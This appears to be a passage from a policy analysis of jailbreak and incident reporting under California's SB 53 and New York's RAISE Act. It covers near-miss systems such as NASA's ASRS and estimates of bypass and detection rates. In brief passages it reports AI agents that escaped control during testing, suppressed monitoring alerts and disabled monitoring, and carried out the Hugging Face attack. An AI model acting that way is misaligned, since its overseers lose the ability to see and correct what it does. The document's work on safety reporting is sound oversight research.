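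Lessons may also arrive late. Cal OES writes after-action reports on wildfires and other disasters, and 23 of them are unfinished, some dating back to 2017, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, quotes a legislator's complaint that the report on the 2018 Camp Fire came out ten months after the Los Angeles wildfires began, about seven years after the Camp Fire itself. The comparison may be unfair, because summarizing a few incident reports is a much smaller job and SB 53 sets a yearly deadline for it. Even so, a lesson that takes a year to reach a developer may be about a model that few people still use.

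The experts who advised Governor Newsom in November proposed requiring Cal OES to investigate after any emergency shutdown of a model, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The Legislature has not adopted the proposal, which would not cover incidents that didn't lead to a shutdown.

### Why a year without reports proves little

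If California's first summary lists no incidents, that won't be a sign that safeguards work. A calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose users make 100,000 harmful attempts a year, and one successful bypass in a million causes enough harm to be reportable on the strict reading of category 2. The expected number of reports a year is the number of attempts times the bypass rate times one in a million. If incidents are rare and independent, the chance of a year with no reports is *e* to the power of minus the expected number.

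| Bypass rate | Successful bypasses | Expected reports in a year | Chance of no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.905 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

If safeguards always failed, developers would therefore file about one report every ten years. A year without reports would be almost as likely in that case as if safeguards stopped 99% of attempts. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely at the start of the year should be about 52% confident in the better safeguards after a year without reports. Reaching 95% would take about 30 years without a report. The calculation also assumes that developers notice and report every qualifying incident. If they miss some, a year without reports is even weaker evidence.

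A single report would be far more informative. In this example, a year with at least one report is about 95 times more likely if the safeguards always fail. But a regulator would get that evidence only after a catastrophe, and even then the explanation might be that the safeguards are fairly good but the chance of harm from each bypass is higher than one in a million.

The broad reading of category 2 would make incident reports more informative about safeguards, because smaller harms would count. If it made reportable harm a hundred times more common, safeguards that always failed would produce an average of ten reports a year, so a year with none would almost rule out that the safeguards always fail. It would still be hard to tell a bypass rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, because the chance of a year with no reports would be about 0.905 at 1% and 0.990 at 0.1%.

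### If developers reported every bypass they detected

A law could require developers to report every bypass they detect, even if no one is hurt. With the same 100,000 attempts, a 1% bypass rate would mean 1,000 successful bypasses. If monitoring detected 20% of them, the state would receive about 200 reports. That number would vary by chance, but in 95 years out of 100 it would be within about 28 of the average (1.96 times the square root of 200). A rise to 300 the next year would almost certainly mean that something had changed.

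The reports alone would not reveal what had changed, because very different safeguards can produce the same number.

| Bypass rate | Successful bypasses | Share detected | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |

Ten more years of reports would give a more precise average, but every row of the table would still fit that average equally well. The total number of attempts is also uncertain. A developer can count the attempts it blocks, but not the bypasses that nobody detects, because they look like ordinary conversations in its records.

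Someone has to measure the detection rate separately. A developer can do this by having testers get past its model's refusals from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the monitoring team, and counting how many of these jailbreaks the team detects.

Suppose the testers plant 400 successful bypasses and the team catches 80. The detection rate is then about 20%, give or take 4 percentage points. With 200 reports from real use, the estimated bypass rate is about 1%, and probably between 0.8% and 1.3%. If the team had caught 40, the estimate would be about 2%.

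The planted attempts have to resemble real ones. If testers use techniques that the monitoring team already knows, while careful criminals try to avoid attention, the test overstates the detection rate and the estimated bypass rate comes out too low. Regulators would also need separate figures for different kinds of harm, because 199 bypasses that produce insults and one that produces weapons advice should not count as 200 equal failures.

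Neither state would see the result of such a test under present law, because jailbreaks that only testers use are not reportable.

### Why better monitoring can make a developer look worse

If a developer raises its detection rate from 20% to 60% and changes nothing else, its 200 reports become 600. If it also halves its bypass rate, from 1% to 0.5%, it will still file 300. A rival that faces the same number of attempts, has a 5% bypass rate and detects 2% of its failures will file 100. Ranking the companies by fewest reports would put the rival first, although its safeguards fail ten times as often.

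Something like this may already affect how people judge OpenAI, although the incidents involve its own agents rather than jailbreaks. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had expanded monitoring of its models during training and evaluation. It said it monitors everything done by GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released that month, including the model's written reasoning.

When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company two months later, his office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents" and said OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. A company that had looked less carefully would have had fewer incidents to admit, so the figure can't show whether OpenAI's agents escape more often than its rivals' do. OpenAI's spokesperson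 said the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Broken monitoring can instead lower a company's incident count. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta notes in his complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so often, the company's count could fall while its problems got worse.

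A rule that punished companies for having many reports would therefore give them a reason to monitor less. Asking for the detection rate along with the number of reports would reduce that problem, since a company could show that its total had risen because it was monitoring more closely.

### What else the laws collect about safeguards

A large developer's framework describes its plans for safeguards, not their results. Changes to the framework may reveal more, because the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If a company tightened its safeguards after a run of serious jailbreaks, the justification might be the first public sign of them. But the company could also cite new industry practice and not mention the jailbreaks.

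Developers publish transparency reports too early to include anything learned from public use of a new model. They may also redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, though they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. The confidential summaries cover in-house use, so they don't include customers' jailbreaks.

Neither law requires a company to publish its bypass rate, but the ban on misleading statements restricts what it can claim if it does. The developer with a 2% bypass rate that detects a tenth of its failures would know of 200 bypasses in 100,000 attempts. It might advertise that its safeguards stop 99.8% of attempts, when they actually stop 98%. If the claim is about catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons, it could be materially misleading. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might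 not protect a company that had never checked how much its monitoring misses.

Employees may know that monitoring misses a lot well before anything appears in a published document. SB 53 protects some of them as whistleblowers, but their reports are exempt from public records requests, so other developers would not normally see what they reported. CalMatters reports that the governor's experts want to extend the protection to contractors and former employees. This would matter if a company used contractors to test its safeguards, because they could be the first to know about a serious failure.

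### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

Developers' duty to follow their own frameworks has already led to a public dispute. On 14 September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year.

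In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The company promised to assess every new model for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a tier from one to three for each risk. Each tier had its own safeguards. The Midas Project found no tiers in the documents for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

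OpenAI told the magazine that it was "confident" it had complied. The company had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It says the newer document explains how its practices correspond to particular legal requirements.

That defense seems stronger for hacking than for loss of control. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk under the older policy, so it can argue that it did the assessment and only left out the new label. But the Midas Project says the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. If so, OpenAI has no equivalent rating to cite for that risk, though it had promised one for every new model. No official or court appears to have ruled on the complaint. If each release counted as one violation, the penalties could total at most $3 million.

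An earlier complaint by the same group, made in February, was more directly about safeguards. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without extra protections that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the protections were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed the model could not. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Unclear rules can benefit the company that wrote them, but they also make complaints like this one more likely.

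The Midas Project could make its September complaint by comparing public documents. It couldn't have checked whether a promise to investigate every serious jailbreak was kept, because the evidence would be inside the company. Even if OpenAI had published the missing tiers, they would not have shown how often users got past a model's safeguards, only the model's risks and the safeguards it needed.

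A large developer could reveal more by promising in its framework, for example, to publish its bypass and detection rates every three months. It would then have to publish them until it changed the framework, and anyone could see if it missed a date. But neither law requires such a promise, and OpenAI's experience may persuade other developers to promise less.

### Who checks the companies

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The Midas Project's complaints fit that prediction fairly well. Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful and describe SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. For incident reports, though, Cal OES's only duty is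 to review what it receives.

A formal investigation may not produce much more information. Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. No court has tested either account. The case does not appear to rest on SB 53's reporting duty. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices.

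Independent auditors may be better placed to measure safeguards. In September, Newsom signed two bills that set up a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In November, his experts proposed independent testing that would go further. Auditors would get enough access to assess models continually and would give regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News reports. With that access, an auditor could plant test bypasses and measure the detection rate without relying on the developer's figures.

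Auditors have reason to be lenient if the companies they audit hire them. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which would also need new legislation.

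## Reporting systems that collect near misses

Some industries collect reports of failures before they cause a disaster. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, and companies that run driverless cars report fairly minor crashes to a federal regulator. Either system could be a model for reporting jailbreaks, but both depend on conditions that AI developers do not yet meet.

### How pilots report their mistakes

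In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. United shared the warning only within the company because it had no channel for telling other airlines. In December a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain. NASA (2013) recounts these events in explaining the origin of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

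The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in May 1975, but pilots had little reason to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the program. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

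Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report anything they think made flying less safe. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has data to the end of 2023, NASA handles each report in roughly this order:

1. Two analysts read it within five working days.
2. They combine it with any other reports of the same event.
3. If it deserves closer study, an analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify details.
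4. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, removes all other identifying data and destroys the original.
5. The anonymous record of a report chosen for closer study goes into a public database.

If a report describes a hazard, NASA can also send an anonymous alert to an organization that can fix it, such as an airport or an FAA office, but NASA cannot order a repair.

The FAA encourages reports by offering limited immunity. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their license if they reported the violation within 10 days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been accidental and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The 10 days run from the violation or from when the pilot knew, or should have known, about it. SB 53's deadline has no "should have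 known" test.

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day. By the end of that year it had received about 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 278 reports. Some alerts prompted changes. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a piece of pavement for an active taxiway. After another, an FAA office found that two of its charts had conflicting information about a holding pattern and arranged to correct them.

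NASA chose these examples, so they don't show how often an alert leads to a repair or prevents an accident. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that it rose by more than 60% between 2020 and 2023, which NASA called a sign of a "healthy safety culture". Part of the rise probably reflects the return of air travel after the pandemic. An online reference entry, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns against treating the reports as a statistically valid dataset. Voluntary reports of jailbreaks could likewise reveal an unknown weakness, but they could not establish the bypass rate.

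### What a version for jailbreaks would need

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting in nine American industries. Wei and Heim regard ASRS as the gold standard for voluntary reporting but are unsure it suits AI. Railroad regulators copied ASRS, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective.

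AI developers may be just as reluctant to join. They compete closely and have often refused to share technical details about their models. The FAA also runs some of its other voluntary programs with labor unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

A near-miss reporting system for jailbreaks would need to be run by an organization that developers trust. Cal OES is more like NASA than the New York office is, because only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The New York office is part of a financial regulator and can penalize a developer that fails to file its disclosure statement. But Cal OES may pass incident reports to the attorney general, and the New York office has to consider doing so. A university or research institute could run the system instead, as long as the law kept its records away from enforcement staff.

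A near-miss reporting system would also need some form of immunity. Wei and Heim found wide agreement among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. Without that protection, a developer that monitors its model closely gives the attorney general more evidence against itself. A state could copy the FAA's approach and waive penalties for a bypass that the developer reported promptly, but not for one that it ignored for months or that led to serious injuries. Even if the state waived the penalty, the attorney general could still find that the developer had broken its own framework.

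Immunity for companies would do little for the people who find jailbreaks. A pilot fears losing his license, while an employee who tests safeguards is more likely to fear losing his job. An outside tester may have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Ganz and Koch say in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators cut protection for outside evaluators from the bill at the last minute, so a developer can use such an agreement to stop an evaluator from warning a regulator. A system modeled on ASRS would have to override those agreements for confidential reports.

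A jailbreak reporting system should not copy ASRS's public database. Publishing the position of a confusing airport sign helps pilots and endangers nobody, but publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers, and the same technique may work on other companies' models after the first company has fixed its own. The host could publish the type of safeguard that failed and send technical details only to developers that need to test for the weakness.

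Users' privacy is also harder to protect. A pilot describes his own conduct and decides what to include, but a developer that reports a jailbreak describes a customer's conversation. That conversation may contain names, medical details or other private facts even after the developer removes the account name. The safest course is to leave the conversation out of routine reports.

### Crash reports for driverless cars

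The system for driverless cars is compulsory. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies had to report serious crashes, such as those that killed someone or set off an airbag, within a day, and include minor ones in a monthly report. A 2025 revision extended the one-day deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of minor crashes with less than $1,000 in property damage.

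That damage threshold is a million times lower than the one in category 2. The reporting test is also easier to apply, because a company can check its records to see whether the driving system was on and doesn't have to decide whether the software materially contributed to the crash. A rule on jailbreaks could use a similar test, such as whether a model gave a user weapons help that the developer's own policy prohibits.

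Crash totals are hard to compare without knowing how far each company's cars drove. A company that reports 12 crashes in 1 million miles has fewer crashes than one that reports 30 in 10 million miles, but its crash rate is four times as high. For jailbreaks, the equivalent of miles driven is the number of harmful attempts, which no developer can count in full.

Crash reports can also miss dangerous behavior, such as when a driverless car blocks an ambulance without hitting anything. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, including by blocking ambulances. In September, California enacted SB 1246, which expands reporting requirements for operators of driverless cars, but most of it takes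 effect only in July 2028.

Car companies have also taken advantage of unclear reporting rules. Wei and Heim report that when NHTSA did not make clear which documents about safety defects manufacturers had to hand over, some denied that defects existed or answered in confusing language. One later recalled vehicles for problems it had said were unrelated to safety. A duty to report every "significant" jailbreak would invite similar arguments unless the rule defined "significant".

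### What AI developers and researchers share now

Wei and Heim distinguish an incident from an "issue", meaning a flaw that could lead to an incident. An incident either causes harm or is a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. By these definitions, a weakness that only a tester has found is an issue. If a malicious user exploits that weakness to get real help with a weapon but is arrested before using the weapon, that is a near miss. Issues and near misses may need separate reporting channels, because testers know about flaws that ordinary users never see.

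Wei and Heim base their case for collecting near misses mostly on data from other fields. In one hospital study they cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and about 82% caused none. If jailbreaks follow a similar pattern, a system that collects only reports of serious harm would miss most of the evidence. But the comparison is loose, because medical errors are usually accidents, while jailbreakers act deliberately and adapt to new safeguards. Wei and Heim also exclude security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, and they note that sharing information about misuse may carry risks.

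Longpre and colleagues' 2025 work on "flaw disclosure," which Wei and Heim mention, focuses on flaws that outsiders find. It proposes a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for sending each report to every company whose models might have the same flaw. The shared system would be especially useful for jailbreaks, since a technique that works on one model often works on others. It remains a proposal, and the closest existing equivalents are individual companies' programs, such as the one Anthropic opened for cyber jailbreaks after the suspension of Fable 5.

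Developers also have a private channel. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement for members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could work much faster than a yearly state summary. However, there seems to be no public count of the jailbreaks members have shared, so outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works. Developers outside the forum may not get the warnings. Competition law can also make companies cautious about sharing information, and Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers clarify how it applies to safety.

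Volunteers and researchers run several public databases, including the AI Incident Database and the AI Vulnerability Database. Anyone can submit a case, but the entries often lack the details needed to learn from them. Wei and Heim add that most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society groups, not from the companies that hold the records.

Research suggests that software could help a state office handle large numbers of reports by grouping similar ones and leaving the unusual or dangerous ones for people to read. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared how people and AI models classified a pilot sample of incidents. After the researchers refined the model's instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human reviewers at least as well as they agreed with one another on all five classification schemes. However, a state office might not want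 Anthropic's model to sort reports about Anthropic.

### What California could change

The case for incident reporting in California goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), an expert report that Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047. The report argued that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and it recommended "adverse event reporting", a medical term for collecting reports of harm after a product goes on sale. Existing regulators could then act on many of the problems it revealed, and the state could see where it needed new powers.

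This argument mainly concerns harm that has already occurred, so it does not clearly support reporting harmless jailbreaks. But the experts also wanted the reporting threshold to follow from the policy's purpose, and they wanted the state to be able to revise it. If the purpose is to monitor how models behave after release, a threshold of 50 casualties is a strange choice. The experts also recommended a safe harbor (legal protection) for outside evaluators.

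In the November 2026 Carnegie study, Ziosi and colleagues treat SB 53 as a first step and urge California to strengthen the organizations that test models. One co-author, Kevin Wei, is also the lead author of the comparison of nine industries. Another, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES, so the study's advice may reach the officials who will sort California's reports. But better sorting won't help with jailbreaks that developers never have to report.

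California's reporting portal could already accept some near misses. The governor's office described it as a channel for companies and the public to report "potential" critical safety incidents. A tester could use it to report a universal jailbreak, but Cal OES would not have to review the report. A developer could also submit a voluntary report but would gain no immunity from penalties.

A wider duty to report would need new legislation. In his September order, Newsom asked for recommendations on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). That change would cover some near misses, since the attack injured nobody, but it would still leave out most jailbreaks.

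Governor-elect Becerra has pledged to move quickly on AI legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If legislators want to include misuse, they could require reports of a few dangerous kinds of jailbreak and set up a voluntary channel for the rest. Wei and Heim's comparison supports this split. Mandatory reporting usually covers severe events and helps hold companies accountable, while near-miss systems are usually voluntary and meant for learning. They warn that a single system rarely serves both purposes well, because the threat of fines discourages people from volunteering information.

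Mandatory reporting can also improve companies' behavior. Wei and Heim cite a study that found about 10% fewer complaints of identity theft where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. An exemption for jailbreaks that a developer considers harmless could create a similar loophole.

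### Whether New York can require near-miss reports by rule

New York may not need a new law, because section 1429 of the RAISE Act, which gives the state office its rulemaking power, also lets the office "consider additional reporting or publication requirements", including "post-critical safety incident information".

The office's authority is strongest after an incident has happened. It could require the developer to explain which safeguard failed, when the weakness first appeared and how many other users had exploited it. Some of those earlier bypasses would be near misses, so the office would learn about them in much the same way as European regulators do under the EU's code. But if no critical safety incident occurred, the office would not learn about any near misses.

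A rule that covered near misses on their own would be easier to challenge, because the office cannot rewrite the RAISE Act's definition of a critical safety incident by rule. A developer could also argue that "consider" does not mean "impose", and that legislators deliberately chose a definition that usually requires harm. New York's courts can strike down rules in which an agency makes a policy choice that belongs to the legislature, as the state's highest court did in 1987 when it rejected statewide limits on indoor smoking.

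The office would have good replies. There would be little point in letting it consider requirements that it could never impose. The act's list of possible requirements is also expressly incomplete, and one item goes beyond the rest of the act. Section 1429 lets the office consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, which they must otherwise publish but not submit. Legislators therefore seem to have expected some new duties.

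Whether a court would uphold the rule may depend on how the office writes it. A court would probably reject a rule declaring that a universal jailbreak is a "critical safety incident". A rule requiring large developers to send a summary of serious safeguard failures every three months, without calling them incidents, would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. The summaries would add a source of information without changing the statutory definition. They would also reduce the number of separate filings, and the office could ask for an individual report only when a bypass let users get help with mass-casualty weapons.

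The office could also hire enough analysts without competing for general state funds, because section 1428 requires large frontier developers to cover the cost of administering the act. A well-staffed program can screen hundreds of reports a day, as ASRS does.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem. The act's exemption from New York's public records law does not mention reports of near misses. Other exemptions in that law might protect a description of a working jailbreak, but a developer could not be sure. The office should therefore not collect such descriptions unless legislators extend the act's exemption.

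Enforcement would be uncertain too. The penalty for failing to report an incident would not apply to events that are not incidents under the act. The attorney general might instead rely on the penalty for failing to transmit a required document, if a court agreed that the act covers documents required by rule. If the office decided that its power was too weak, it could ask for a clearer one in its yearly report, which must include any changes to the act that it recommends.

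### What a useful jailbreak report would contain

A developer could give a state office most of what it needs in six short entries. The example below is invented.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 2.1, released on 2 March 2027 |
| Safeguard layer | Refusal training and the output classifier failed; account monitoring worked |
| How found | The developer's monitoring, on 11 March |
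| Attempts seen | 340 attempts from 12 accounts between 3 and 11 March, of which 85 succeeded |
| Time to fix | Six days after discovery |
| Retest result | 50 of 200 test attempts succeeded before the fix, and none of 200 afterward |

None of these entries describes the technique or reveals what a particular user wrote. The developer would have to keep the technical details so it could share them securely with other developers. The form could also include a field for the kind of harm the users sought.

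The model version lets the office check whether an update introduced a weakness or brought back an old one. Knowing which safeguard layer failed would help the office find patterns across companies. If output classifiers from four developers failed in the same month, the office could warn a fifth before anyone attacked its model. How the developer found the bypass gives some indication of how well it monitors its models. If most of a company's reports begin with a call from a journalist or an outside tester, its own staff are probably missing many bypasses.

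The attempts entry covers only attempts the developer detected, so the office would also need the developer's detection rate. The reported time to fix could also mislead. In the example, users could exploit the weakness for eight days before the developer noticed it and for six more before the fix. A developer that reported only the six days would seem to have responded faster than it did.

The developer should report how many attempts the testers made in the retest. If none of 200 independent attempts succeeds, the technique's true bypass rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence, and with only 20 attempts it could be as high as about 14%. The developer should also report how many harmless requests the new safeguard blocks. Otherwise, a classifier that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect result.
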